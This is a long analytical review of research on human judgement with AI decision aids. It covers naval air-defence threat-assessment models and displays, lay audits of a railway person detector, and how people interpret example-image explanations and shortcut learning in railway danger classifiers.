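Liebhaber and Feher built a model of the steps that officers seem to follow. An officer first guesses the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. This guess brings up a template for that type, which contains the cues worth checking, the expected range for each and a baseline threat rating. The researchers inferred from the cues officers chose that officers use templates, but did not study how an officer selects a template.

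In the model, the officer then compares the aircraft with the template, one cue at a time. A reading outside the expected range lowers the aircraft's fit to the template by the weight of that cue, and a reading inside the range raises it. The officer always checks the six critical cues and stops if all six are as expected. Otherwise, the officer works through the template's remaining cues until the fit is back to 100% or no cues are left.

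When a reading does not fit the template, the officer may reconcile the two by attributing the reading to some other cause or by guessing at an intention that would account for it. Participants offered such explanations in about 36% of cases and otherwise left the conflict unexplained. The researchers found no evidence that anyone switched templates in response to conflicting data.

Each reading also moves the threat rating, which runs from 1 to 7, up or down from its baseline. In coastal waters, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. These adjustments are based on experienced personnel's judgments of how threatening different readings were.

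The table applies the model to one aircraft. The scale and the speed adjustment are as published. The rest is invented for illustration, including the weights (12 percentage points for altitude, 6 for the airlane, 4 for radar and 3 for speed) and the choice of speed as the seventh cue.

| Cue | Reading | Expected of an airliner? | Fit | Threat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Airliner template | | 100% | 2.0 |
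| Origin | Country with regular civilian flights | Yes | 100% | 2.0 |
| IFF mode | Civilian signal | Yes | 100% | 2.0 |
| Intelligence report | Nothing about this aircraft | Yes | 100% | 2.0 |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet | No | 88% | 2.8 |
| Proximity to an airlane | Inside the airlane | Yes | 94% | 2.5 |
| Radar signature | Weather radar | Yes | 98% | 2.5 |
| Speed | 250 knots | Yes | 100% | 2.7 |

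The low altitude is the only conflict, and the officer might explain it by supposing that the airliner has just taken off. Because of this conflict, the model also checks speed, which restores the fit to 100% and ends the assessment. A speed of 500 knots would also be unexpected, so the fit would fall to 95%, the rating would rise to 4.3, and the model would check more cues. But the officer would still treat the aircraft as an airliner, though a strangely fast and low one.

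The officer's first guess can affect the rating more than any single reading. Suppose the officer had started with a fighter template and a baseline of 5.0, also an invented number. If each reading moved the rating by the same amount as before, the aircraft flying at 250 knots would end at 5.7 instead of 2.7. In practice, more of the readings would conflict with a fighter template, so the officer would check further cues. These might lower the rating, but an officer who never changed template would still think the aircraft was a fighter behaving oddly.

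### How well the model matches experts

Liebhaber and Feher turned the model into a rule-based algorithm and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, so the algorithm accounted for about half of the variation in the participants' ratings (0.708 squared). The algorithm differed from the participants no more than they differed from one another.

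This result is imprecise. If the published significance level (p = .022) came from a standard test, the sample was about ten aircraft. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The test data also came from the same earlier report as the ranking of the cues, which may have made agreement more likely.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the algorithm's ratings matched the officers'. The algorithm did give enemy aircraft higher ratings than friendly ones, as the officers did, but the scenarios were experimental. An algorithm that copies officers' reasoning may also copy their mistakes, and this one stays with its starting template as they did. If a display presents the algorithm's rating as a second opinion, an officer could mistake a rating based on reasoning like his own for independent support.

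### The proposed display

Liebhaber and Feher designed a window that opens when an officer selects an aircraft on the map. The small version shows the aircraft's type and bearing, and a graph of its threat rating over time. The expanded version lists the algorithm's cues with their current readings. A bar to the left of a reading means that it raises the threat rating, and a bar to the right means that it lowers it. Longer bars mean a larger effect. For the aircraft in the table, the longest bar would be to the left of the altitude reading, with a shorter one below it for speed, and the airlane would have a bar on the right. A separate list ranks all nearby aircraft by threat.

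The explanation can be faithful because the guidelines require the display to show the same cues that the algorithm uses. The algorithm adjusts its threat rating by a known amount for each cue, so the bars can show what produced the result. However, the paper describes the bars in two ways. In one guideline, they show how far a reading is from its expected value, but in the description of the window, they show the reading's effect on the threat rating. These can differ because an unusually high altitude is unexpected for an airliner but doesn't make it more dangerous.

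The designers intended most features to counter a particular weakness in officers' judgement:

- The full list of cues should stop officers from relying on a few favourites.
- Separate sides for supporting and opposing evidence should make it harder to overlook facts that contradict a first impression. Psychologists call the tendency to favour confirming evidence confirmation bias.
- The length of the bars should show when a cue near the top of the list has little effect on the rating, so that officers do not give it too much weight merely because they read it first.
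- The rating history should help officers follow how an aircraft has behaved and build a coherent account of it.
- The words "high", "medium" and "low" replace numbers, which officers thought would make a subjective judgement look too exact. Some displays for safety drivers in self-driving cars, by contrast, show percentages.

The rating history alone would not have corrected the error on the Vincennes, where the crew needed to see that the aircraft was climbing. A falling threat rating might have hinted at this, but an altitude plot would have shown it directly. The TADMUS system already had such a plot, and Liebhaber and Feher expected their window to be part of a similar system.

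The display does least to counter officers' habit of keeping their first template. Opposing evidence can show an officer that an aircraft matches an airliner poorly, but not that it would match a fighter well. The officers in the studies kept their templates even after seeing conflicting readings. A longer list of conflicts might persuade some to reconsider, but others would explain those away too. Liebhaber and Feher cite earlier interviews with air defence officers, which led to a recommendation that a display should let its user compare alternative hypotheses. Their guidelines include no such comparison, although the earlier TADMUS system offered one.

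### What tests of the earlier system found

Liebhaber and Feher proposed their display without a usability study, and wrote that one would be needed to evaluate and improve it. The closest evidence comes from the TADMUS decision support system, which included Basis for Assessment, a forerunner of the evidence window.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison write in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that that module listed the evidence for an assessment, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. An officer could explore explanations of the aircraft as a threat and as a non-threat. The assumptions could also suggest what to find out next. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, judging an aircraft to be a threat may require assuming that it carries a weapon, which the commander could send a friendly aircraft to check.

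Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team handled four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and little time, two with its usual displays and two with the new system added. At set points, the researchers asked the teams which aircraft or ships mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new system, the teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in a scenario, perhaps because the dangerous ones had become obvious by then.

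Teams with the system were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more aircraft, which can provoke a pilot. They did not need to exchange as much basic sensor data by voice. The paper's abstract also reports fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no overall difference in the rate of these messages, though a smaller share of them were questions about speed, altitude and electronic emissions.

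These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they provide little information about lists of evidence, because the researchers could not measure each module's contribution separately. The commanding officers and tactical action officers were looking at the system in about two thirds of the observations, and mostly at its upper half, which showed an aircraft's current data and flight history and the actions due. Basis for Assessment was in the lower half, so the improvement in the teams' performance may have come mainly from the graphs and reminders. Officers did rate Basis for Assessment as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to use it.

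The test also provides better evidence about the Stark's mistake than about the Vincennes'. It measured whether teams noticed critical contacts and defended themselves against real threats. The evidence that the system would prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft came from officers' ratings, which scored Basis for Assessment highly for this purpose. Those ratings may be a good guide to what officers would like to see in a crisis, but they do not show that officers would hold their fire on such aircraft.

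Some of the officers Rummel had interviewed about the earlier designs doubted that they would use an evidence list. One said that an officer who had time to use the window would not need it. Another said he would not test alternative hypotheses because commanders accept or reject an identification that others have worked out. Most of those asked preferred an unfiltered list, although too few gave a preference for the result to be statistically reliable. Several did not want the system to withhold any information, even information that was the same for every hypothesis.

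The officers were also divided about a matrix that compared an aircraft's readings with the normal values for several types. Such a matrix comes closer to challenging an officer's template because it shows how well each alternative fits. One commanding officer said that his teams had tried something similar in training and found that "good guys could be shot" if the user followed it blindly. Another participant called the matrix "more usable and more dangerous" than a simpler graph. A later version of the TADMUS system dropped the comparison module because officers had neither liked it nor used it as the designers intended.

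### Whether to follow the experts' order

Liebhaber and Feher wanted the list to follow the order in which officers already weigh the cues. Officers can then find the readings they want quickly, and the display fits the way they build an account of an aircraft. They may also be more willing to use a screen that suits their habits.

The same order could strengthen the habits that cause mistakes. The proposed window makes the six critical cues brighter than the rest, and officers in the model stop after those six if nothing looks wrong. A hostile aircraft with an ordinary origin, signal, altitude and route might therefore pass without anyone considering its course. The other ships warned the Stark about this cue when they said the plane was heading towards it. On the Vincennes, the experts' order would have placed altitude and the airlane, two of the most useful cues, among the first six, but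 the crew's problem was that they misread the altitude.

Liebhaber and Feher recognised the risk. They cite research showing that the order of information affected the judgements of American air defence officers, and they accept that listing cues in the preferred order would not overcome officers' reliance on the first few. They offer the bars as a remedy, since a long bar near the bottom of the list should attract attention even if the officer has not read that far. Nobody had tested whether this works in a crisis.

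An experiment with another part of the TADMUS system suggests how strongly a list can steer experts. In *Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, St. John (1998) showed 16 officers printed snapshots of air defence situations for up to 15 seconds each. Each snapshot included a list of possible responses, but officers could order any response, listed or not. For aircraft that were probably commercial, one version listed only five defensive responses, while another listed the full range.

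Officers who saw the short list gave less assertive orders, and the list influenced the more experienced officers as much as the others. Their ratings of the threat did not change, so the list seems to have affected which actions they considered rather than how they saw the aircraft. When a third version listed every response and used colour to mark the more suitable ones, officers chose much as they did from the plain full list. For aircraft that were probably hostile, which list officers saw made no significant difference.

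If evidence works the same way, leaving a cue off the screen would do more harm than showing it lower down or in a duller colour. This would support Liebhaber and Feher's decision to list all the cues and highlight only six. But St. John varied the list of actions, not the evidence, and an evidence display would need to change threat ratings.

A better design might keep the cues in the familiar order, so that officers know where to look, and add a separate line for the reading that most contradicts the current classification. The display could also name the type of aircraft that would fit the readings better next to that line. To test this, researchers would need some aircraft whose first few readings point to the wrong type and others that officers would normally classify correctly. They could then count how often each version of the display led officers to correct a wrong first guess or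 abandon a right one.

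## People rating a person detector for trains

While train drivers and naval officers mostly judge a situation, a safety auditor has to judge the AI system itself, often by looking at its output for many images and deciding whether the errors are acceptable. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the railway industry already uses explanations on production models, such as those that recognise trackside signals, and that knowing what a model focused on helps specialists debug and validate it.

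*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) examines what people's judgements of these systems depend on. Müller asked members of the public to act as auditors of an AI system that detects people near railway tracks.

### Three simulated audits

Each of the three experiments had 33 new participants from a university participant pool in Dresden. They learned from a short video that the AI's only task was to detect people, and that it could not assess risks such as whether somebody might step onto the tracks. They then judged 48 sequences of ten still images, which Müller had picked from videos so that people or the train visibly moved between images. Most of the sequences came from a dataset published in *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) for training systems to detect people in the path of a train. These sequences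 show people in a shunting yard, for example crossing the tracks or lying on them, and the rest show ordinary passengers at stations.

Participants saw each original image next to a copy in which transparent red ellipses covered the people the AI had supposedly detected. Müller made these highlights by hand instead of using a real AI, to control which errors appeared and to show different errors on the same images. For each image, participants rated "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. They then watched the sequence again, rated it as a whole and explained their rating in writing.

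In every experiment, a third of the sequences contained no errors. In another third, the AI missed people who were hard to see or recognise, for example because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Müller calls these plausible misses. The remaining third differed between experiments:

- In experiment 1, the AI missed people in plain sight (implausible misses).
- In experiment 2, it found everybody but also highlighted an object, such as a safety vest or a poster showing people (false alarms).
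- In experiment 3, it made a plausible miss and a false alarm in the same sequence.

### How much each error cost

The table shows the average ratings for whole sequences.

| Experiment | No errors | Plausible misses | Remaining third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (implausible misses) |
| 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarms) |
| 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (both errors) |

In experiment 1, a plausible miss lowered the AI's rating by about 29 points, and an implausible one lowered it by only 12 more. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the average rating was only about 70. Participants may have rated implausible misses lower because they expected the AI to see whatever they could. Müller suggests two other reasons for the difference. People who are hard to see are often far away, so the train may still have time to brake. These people also tended to appear early in a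 sequence, before they came closer. In a plausible miss, the AI therefore often needed longer to find someone, whereas in an implausible miss it lost someone it had already found.

A false alarm lowered the rating by about 16 points on its own, but by only 6 when the AI also missed a person. A single score for a scene with several errors can therefore hide some of them. Participants may also have been too lenient about false alarms, since needless emergency braking can be dangerous. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, analysed the hazards of an experimental emergency braking system for cars. They judged that braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can be fatal, and that the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

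The number of images in which the AI missed people had a limited effect on ratings. In experiment 1, the average rating was 68.9 when the AI missed people in two of the ten images. It fell to between 55 and 58 when the AI missed them in three or more, with no significant difference between three images and all ten. The other experiments showed the same pattern.

Ratings also depended on whether participants scored a whole sequence or its individual images. A sequence with implausible misses averaged 53.9 when participants rated it as a whole, but its individual images averaged 69.0. Two audits of the same detector could therefore reach different results just because one used scores per sequence and the other used scores per image.

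Participants rated the AI more harshly when it missed the only person in the scene. For plausible misses in experiment 1, the rating was 57.4 with one person present, 72.6 with two to four, 75.9 with five to seven and 58.7 with eight or more. Müller attributes the drop for the largest groups to the choice of images, because these groups were often in danger, for instance while crossing the tracks.

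### Position relative to the tracks

Müller also sorted the missed people by their distance from the train and by whether they were in its path, meaning the area where a passing train would hit them. These are the ratings for plausible misses in experiment 1:

| Distance from the train | In the train's path | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 metres | 36.3 | 68.6 |
| 40 to 80 metres | 56.9 | 76.5 |
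| Over 80 metres | 62.3 | 81.9 |

The highest and lowest ratings were 45.6 points apart, a bigger difference than any other factor produced. In the other two experiments, the corresponding differences were 41.8 and 40.1. A person's position could matter more than how visible they were. The AI was rated lower for missing a hard-to-see person on the track just ahead than for missing someone in plain sight close to the train but outside its path, for which the average rating was 63.7.

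"Strongest" here means the largest difference in points. By partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size that also reflects how consistent participants were, the type of error had a larger effect than position (0.87 against 0.59 in experiment 1). All three experiments used the same 48 sequences, so they show that the result holds for different groups of people but don't test whether it holds for different scenes. Position also varied together with other features of the images, such as size, because people close to the train look larger. Size cannot explain the whole effect, because at each distance the rating was 20 to 32 points lower for people in the train's path.

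Participants rated this way although the video had told them that the AI could not assess danger. A few wrote that they had marked the AI down for highlighting people who were obviously safe, which was its task. They were exceptions, since sequences without errors still received an average rating of about 95. Other participants praised the AI for highlighting people who were still too far away for them to see.

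### Confusion or sensible weighting

Müller suggests that participants may have judged the detector on preventing collisions, a larger task than its own. The best evidence is that some of them gave lower ratings when it correctly highlighted people who were safe. Considering some errors more serious than others would not explain those ratings, because highlighting a safe person is not an error. Several participants also objected when the AI did not highlight a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks, or argued that objects should count as people if somebody might be inside. An auditor who thinks this way might rate a false alarm favourably.

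However, participants could have understood the detector's task and still considered some misses worse than others. The video had introduced the study as research on how people evaluate the safety of AI systems, and the question about the AI's "job" did not tell them to ignore the consequences of an error. Their ratings fit this reading, since they rated missing a person outside the train's path lower than a false alarm only when that person was close to the train.

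Engineers also weight errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how hard a self-driving car would have to brake because of a miss, and how much speed it would lose because of a false alarm. The paper notes that standard scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a road scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms. The detector's safety score was still zero, because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist at risk.

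For trains, the formal goals take a person's position into account. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical goals, which include recognising people who unintentionally enter the space a train needs to pass or the area where its suction could pull them in. A participant who considered a miss in the train's path especially serious was applying much the same standard.

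Both explanations are probably partly right. Sensible weighting can account for most of the effect of position on ratings of misses, but the complaints about correct highlights show that at least a few participants confused the tasks. It is impossible to tell from a single score whether sensible weighting or confusion caused a low rating.

Even if participants were right to treat some errors as worse than others, they may have chosen the wrong weights. They penalised misses close to the train most, but a fast train cannot stop for someone 40 metres ahead. If a train brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared (an invented but plausible figure), it needs about 34 metres to stop from 25 kilometres per hour and about 550 metres from 100. The participants' priorities make some sense in a shunting yard, but on a main line the detector has to find people much further away. A miss at long range is harmless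 only if the detector finds the person in a later image, while the train can still stop.

Danger to pedestrians is also hard to measure, because they can change direction suddenly. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on simulated road accidents. Time to collision, a common measure, identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical. A new measure that allows for sudden changes of direction identified 45%.

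Weighting errors by their consequences can also hide a weakness in the detector. Suppose a detector cannot recognise crouching people. It might score around 80 if the test images show them only at a safe distance from the track, but below 40 if the images show them on the track just ahead. An audit with too many safe scenes could therefore pass a detector that will later miss somebody in danger.

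Müller mainly worries that auditors may hold an AI system to standards it cannot meet. But the journal version, *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025), adds that people naturally process objects and danger together, and that developers might want future AI systems to do the same.

### What an audit form should state

An audit form can keep the two tasks apart by stating what the detector has to do and which other part of the system judges danger. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) already ask developers to document a component's role and the safety requirements that apply to it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

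Borg and colleagues followed this guidance for their car. The system as a whole must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Radar detects objects and calculates the time to collision, and the AI component determines whether each object is a pedestrian. The AI component has its own requirements, which apply when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. For example, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. These requirements take danger into account, but the AI component does not have to assess it.

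A form for a railway detector could similarly specify where and at what distance the AI must detect people, and for how many consecutive images it may lose them. It should also specify that highlighting a safe person is correct. Auditors would then give two scores, one for whether the AI detected everyone it had to, and one for how serious its errors would be for the train. A missed person far from the tracks would lower the first score but hardly affect the second.

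The separate scores are important because position affected the ratings of Müller's participants even though they had already heard what the AI could not do. Nobody has tested a form with separate scores on them. A simple experiment could give one group this form and another group the single scale. If the form works, a missed person's position should affect the score for seriousness but not the score for detection.

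Müller also recommends adding a separate scale for strengths, which would let auditors record unusually good performance. Participants treated a high score as the default and subtracted points for errors, so the AI got no extra credit for finding fifteen people instead of one.

### What the red highlights explained

The highlights showed which people the AI had detected but not why, although the label above them, "This is what the AI has attended to", might suggest that they explained more. Each ellipse covered a whole body in a uniform colour, so participants could not tell whether the AI had supposedly responded to a face, a safety vest or the background. In a false alarm, they could see which object the AI had mistaken for a person but not what had caused the error. Müller suggests that concept-based explanations could help.

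The colour may have added to the confusion, although Müller did not test this. Red often signals danger, so a red ellipse over a passenger waiting safely on a platform could look like a false warning. *RailSafeNet* (2025) describes a tram safety system that detects people and objects, then grades the danger by their distance from the rails, using yellow, orange and red zones. A display for auditors could use a neutral outline for everyone the AI has detected and reserve these colours for danger, so that auditors could see separately whom the AI detected and whom it judged to be in danger.

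The distinction changes when the AI's task includes judging danger. In a later study by Müller and Klausing (2026), participants rated example images that explained why a simulated AI had called a scene dangerous.

### Few behavioural cues and no mental states

Participants' written explanations were mostly about whom the AI had detected or missed. When participants described the people in the images, they usually said where those people were. In experiment 1, 15% of explanations mentioned the distance to the train and 14% mentioned that somebody was on the tracks. Only 4% mentioned movement, and fewer than 1% mentioned what a person might do next. According to Müller, participants never mentioned inferences about what people perceived or intended, whereas expert drivers mention many.

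Müller gives two possible reasons. Participants may have lacked the drivers' expertise, or they may have left behaviour out of their ratings because they did not expect an AI to interpret it. If the second reason is right, they made allowances for the AI's inability to interpret behaviour but not for its inability to assess danger, even though they had heard about the latter.

The two groups were also asked different questions, with the drivers judging how dangerous a scene was and Müller's participants judging how well an AI had done its job. Müller's participants may have used behavioural cues to judge the danger without considering them relevant to the rating. Like the drivers, they did not mention everything that influenced them. Only 7% of the explanations in experiment 1 referred explicitly to danger, so an auditor who read them without the scores could easily have underestimated the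 effect of position.

Müller expects experts would have rated the detector differently. AI specialists might pay more attention to what the system can do, and railway specialists might focus even more on danger. If both groups rated the same sequences, researchers could see whether professional knowledge reduces or worsens the confusion between the two tasks.

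## Example images that explain why a scene was called dangerous

Example images are pictures that an AI system treats as similar to a scene. They can show what the system has recognised in the scene, which the red ellipses in the detector study could not. If all the pictures show people standing on railway tracks, the system has probably responded to people on tracks, but if they all show the same shed, it may have responded to the shed.

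Viewers have to notice what repeats across the example images and then decide whether a good model would rely on it. Müller studied how people handle this in two experiments on railway danger, the second with Wiebke Klausing. Participants wanted the examples to match the classified scene closely, and very few gave the AI lower ratings when all its examples had the same background.

### How the system chooses the images

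Image classifiers are usually neural networks made up of layers. Each layer contains channels that respond to particular patterns, such as strokes, fur or eyes. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a method that turns these channels into pictures:

1. The network classifies an image, for example as a dog.
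2. The method works backwards from this result and calculates how much each channel contributed to it. Achtibat and colleagues call this contribution the channel's relevance.
3. It selects the channels with the highest relevance, one of which might respond to fur.
4. It searches a collection of images for those in which the same channel was most relevant to the answer "dog".
5. It displays these images and can hide the parts that did not matter to the channel.

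The viewer sees a dozen patches of fur and concludes that fur helped the network recognise the dog.

In the second step, the method divides the network's score among the channels in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and three channels contributed 60%, 30% and 10% of it. Their relevance is then 6, 3 and 1. The method divides each channel's relevance among the channels of the layer below in the same way, and so on down to the pixels.

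Relevance is a better guide than response strength for choosing example images, because a channel can respond strongly to something that does not support the decision. In one network that Achtibat and colleagues examined, several channels responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" but against "laptop". Examples chosen by response alone might have led a viewer to think that round buttons helped the network recognise a laptop.

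*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses small crops instead of whole images. It breaks down the network's responses to many crops into a few recurring patterns and shows the crops that express each pattern most strongly. To find out how important a pattern is, it varies the pattern's strength inside the network and measures how much the output changes.

### Why a watermark is easier than a distance

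Achtibat and colleagues used their method to examine how a network recognised a photograph of a safe. A heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, which contained a watermark. The example images for the most relevant channels showed thin white strokes in written characters, so the network was evidently using the watermark. One of these channels also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers, because photographs of those objects carried similar watermarks.

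This discovery was relatively easy to interpret. A watermark occupies one patch of the image, so the method can cut out that patch and show little else. It also takes no special knowledge to see that a watermark does not make an object a safe.

A person's distance from the track is harder to show because it is a relation between two things. The example image has to include both the person and the rail, so it also shows the person's clothes, posture and surroundings. The viewer has to compare the gap across several pictures, although a metre looks shorter when the camera is further away. The viewer also has to check whether anything else repeats. If distance, direction, action and background can each stay the same or vary, there are 16 possible combinations.

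### A useful generalisation or a mistake

Suppose a man is walking on the tracks and the AI calls the scene dangerous. If the example images show people walking, standing and sitting on tracks, the AI may have learned to recognise a person on the tracks whatever they are doing, in which case it should also recognise the danger when somebody is kneeling there. If all the examples show people standing, the AI seems to have mistaken the man's walking for standing.

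Müller tested in 2025 whether people distinguish these two cases, and *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) took that experiment as its starting point. Thirty-three participants judged 60 decisions by a simulated AI about whether a railway scene was dangerous. They said whether they agreed with each decision, then saw five example images and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings, with a man walking on the tracks as the example. The last column covers only cases in which the AI called a scene dangerous and the participant agreed.

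| Type of explanation | What the examples showed | All cases | Agreed on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 90.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 78.5 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 81.3 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 | 65.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 44.3 |

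Participants rated generalisations lower than precise matches and no higher than cases where the AI got the action wrong. They were much stricter when the AI got the relation to the tracks wrong.

Many participants seem to have understood the general idea, judging by the labels they wrote for each set of examples. For generalisations, 94% of the labels mentioned the relation to the tracks, and only 37% mentioned an action. A label such as "person on tracks" correctly names the feature the examples share. But when participants explained their ratings, they complained that examples were too imprecise or too different from one another, never that they were too precise. They may have assumed the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures possible.

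Their preference was not necessarily a mistake. Müller and Klausing acknowledge that a person's action can affect how dangerous a scene is, so an AI that ignores it may lose useful information. Someone sitting on the tracks, for example, will probably take longer to move away than someone walking across them. A fairer test would use a feature that doesn't affect danger.

### When a constant background is a warning

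An AI's answer can depend on a background that has no bearing on the danger. In an invented example, a railway company trains a model on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless scenes. For safety reasons, it stages all the dangerous scenes in one yard, next to a red shed, and photographs the harmless ones at ordinary stations. The model learns that a red shed means danger. It classifies other pictures from the same collection perfectly, because every dangerous one contains the shed.

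At a new station, the model classifies a scene with a child on the tracks as harmless because there is no shed in the image. In the yard, it raises the alarm for a worker eating lunch ten metres from the nearest rail. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model uses an irrelevant feature instead of the relevant ones because they occurred together in its training data. Müller and Klausing distinguish this from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples in too much detail and uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones.

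Example images can reveal both problems. Suppose the model correctly raises the alarm for a man half a metre from the rail in the yard, and the system retrieves five examples from a large and varied collection:

- If the model has learned to recognise closeness to the track, the examples show people near the rail in several different places.
- If it has learned the shortcut, the shed appears in all five, but the people are at various distances from the rail.
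- If it has overfitted, all five show somebody close to the rail beside the shed.

The last set suggests that the model detects the danger only when both the shed and the person are present, so it might miss the child at the new station. Yet this set looks the most convincing because it most closely resembles the classified scene.

The strength of the warning depends on how much of the collection comes from the yard. If a fifth of the pictures do and the model ignores location, the chance that five independently chosen examples all come from there is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If four fifths do, the chance is about 1 in 3, and the repetition means little. The examples have to come from a collection in which danger and location vary independently. The company's own training data would be useless because every dangerous picture in it contains the shed, so even a model that responded only to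 closeness would retrieve five pictures of the shed.

This problem could easily arise in practice because researchers cannot ask people to lie in front of trains on a working line. In the detector study, such scenes came from a shunting yard.

A repeated setting can also be a legitimate cue. Train drivers judge people on a platform differently from people on the open line, so a good model might well retrieve several platform scenes. The viewer has to decide whether the repeated part of the setting affects the danger.

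### Four features, kept the same or varied

Müller and Klausing tested whether people treat a constant background as a warning. Each of the 59 participants completed 128 trials with a simulated AI that classified people near railway tracks as in danger or not. In each trial, participants saw the scene and the AI's decision, said whether they agreed, and then saw five example images. They again rated, from 0 to 100, how well the AI had done its job.

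The researchers independently varied four features of the examples: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing, their action and the background. The first three were relevant to danger. All the pictures came from a railway testing facility, and their backgrounds differed only superficially. A feature that was "the same" matched the classified scene in all five examples, while a "varied" feature matched it in only two or three.

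| Feature | Same | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred all three relevant features to stay the same. This preference was largest for distance, just as a person's position relative to the tracks had strongly affected ratings of the detector. Participants should have preferred a varied background, but their ratings hardly differed, and the small difference, which was not statistically significant, favored a constant one. Judging by the published test statistic, the true average preference was probably between about 3 points for a constant background and 0.3 points for a varied one, so any preference for a varied background was probably very small.

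An average difference near zero could hide two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individual participants. For 40 of the 59, the average ratings for constant and varied backgrounds differed by less than 5 points. Of the rest, 14 preferred a constant background and 5 preferred a varied one.

A video in the instructions had warned participants that examples could be too similar to the classified image, and that the AI might then fail to recognise other images. However, the video used recognising a dog to explain this, and participants may not have applied the lesson to the scenery behind a person on the railway.

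Müller and Klausing suspect that participants may have asked whether each feature matters to danger, which is easier to answer than what the AI relied on. The background doesn't matter to danger, so they ignored it. Ignoring irrelevant features works well for judging the scene but fails for judging the AI, because the AI may wrongly rely on them.

Participants may also have treated the examples like a human explanation, though the researchers call this highly speculative. A teacher who wants to show why distance matters might photograph the same man one metre and five metres from the same track, because a constant background makes the change in distance easier to see. In the AI's examples, however, a constant background may mean that the AI depends on the background.

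Müller and Klausing also conclude that participants sometimes rewarded shortcut learning. When the distance varied but the action stayed the same, participants rated the AI higher if the background also stayed the same. The researchers suggest that participants wanted the AI to get at least something right.

The evidence that participants rewarded a shortcut is weaker than the evidence that they did not reward a varied background. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a constant background when all three relevant features vary, but participants had no significant preference in that combination. The analysis also tested 31 main effects and interactions, so one or two could have appeared significant by chance.

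### Studies in which people did find the bias

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. One, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background. Participants studied pictures with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, then had to predict the model's answers for new pictures without explanations. Müller and Klausing cite this as a study of concept-based explanations, but Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps.

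Fel and colleagues later used the same test for their crops. Over three sessions, participants correctly predicted between 56% and 66% of the model's answers without explanations, 78% to 86% with the most helpful heat map, and 91% to 97% with the crops and a map of where each pattern occurred. The crops also helped participants predict how a model classified leaves, but not how it confused two species of fox.

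Achtibat and colleagues trained one model to rely on a thick black border around images and another to ignore it. They asked groups of 25 online participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants who saw example images answered correctly in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With the next best method, a heat map, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%.

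These participants had an easier task than Müller and Klausing's in two ways. First, snow and borders can fill a crop or stand out at the edge of an image, so viewers do not have to find them in a complete scene with several changing features. Second, the questions were about the model's behaviour. To predict its answers, participants had to learn that it used snow, but not decide whether this was a fault. Achtibat and colleagues even named the border in their question. Müller and Klausing's participants might have done better if they had been asked, "Did the AI use the background?"

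Knowing what to look for seems to matter a great deal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the models relied on an irrelevant artefact in the images, and only some participants learned in advance which artefacts might be present.

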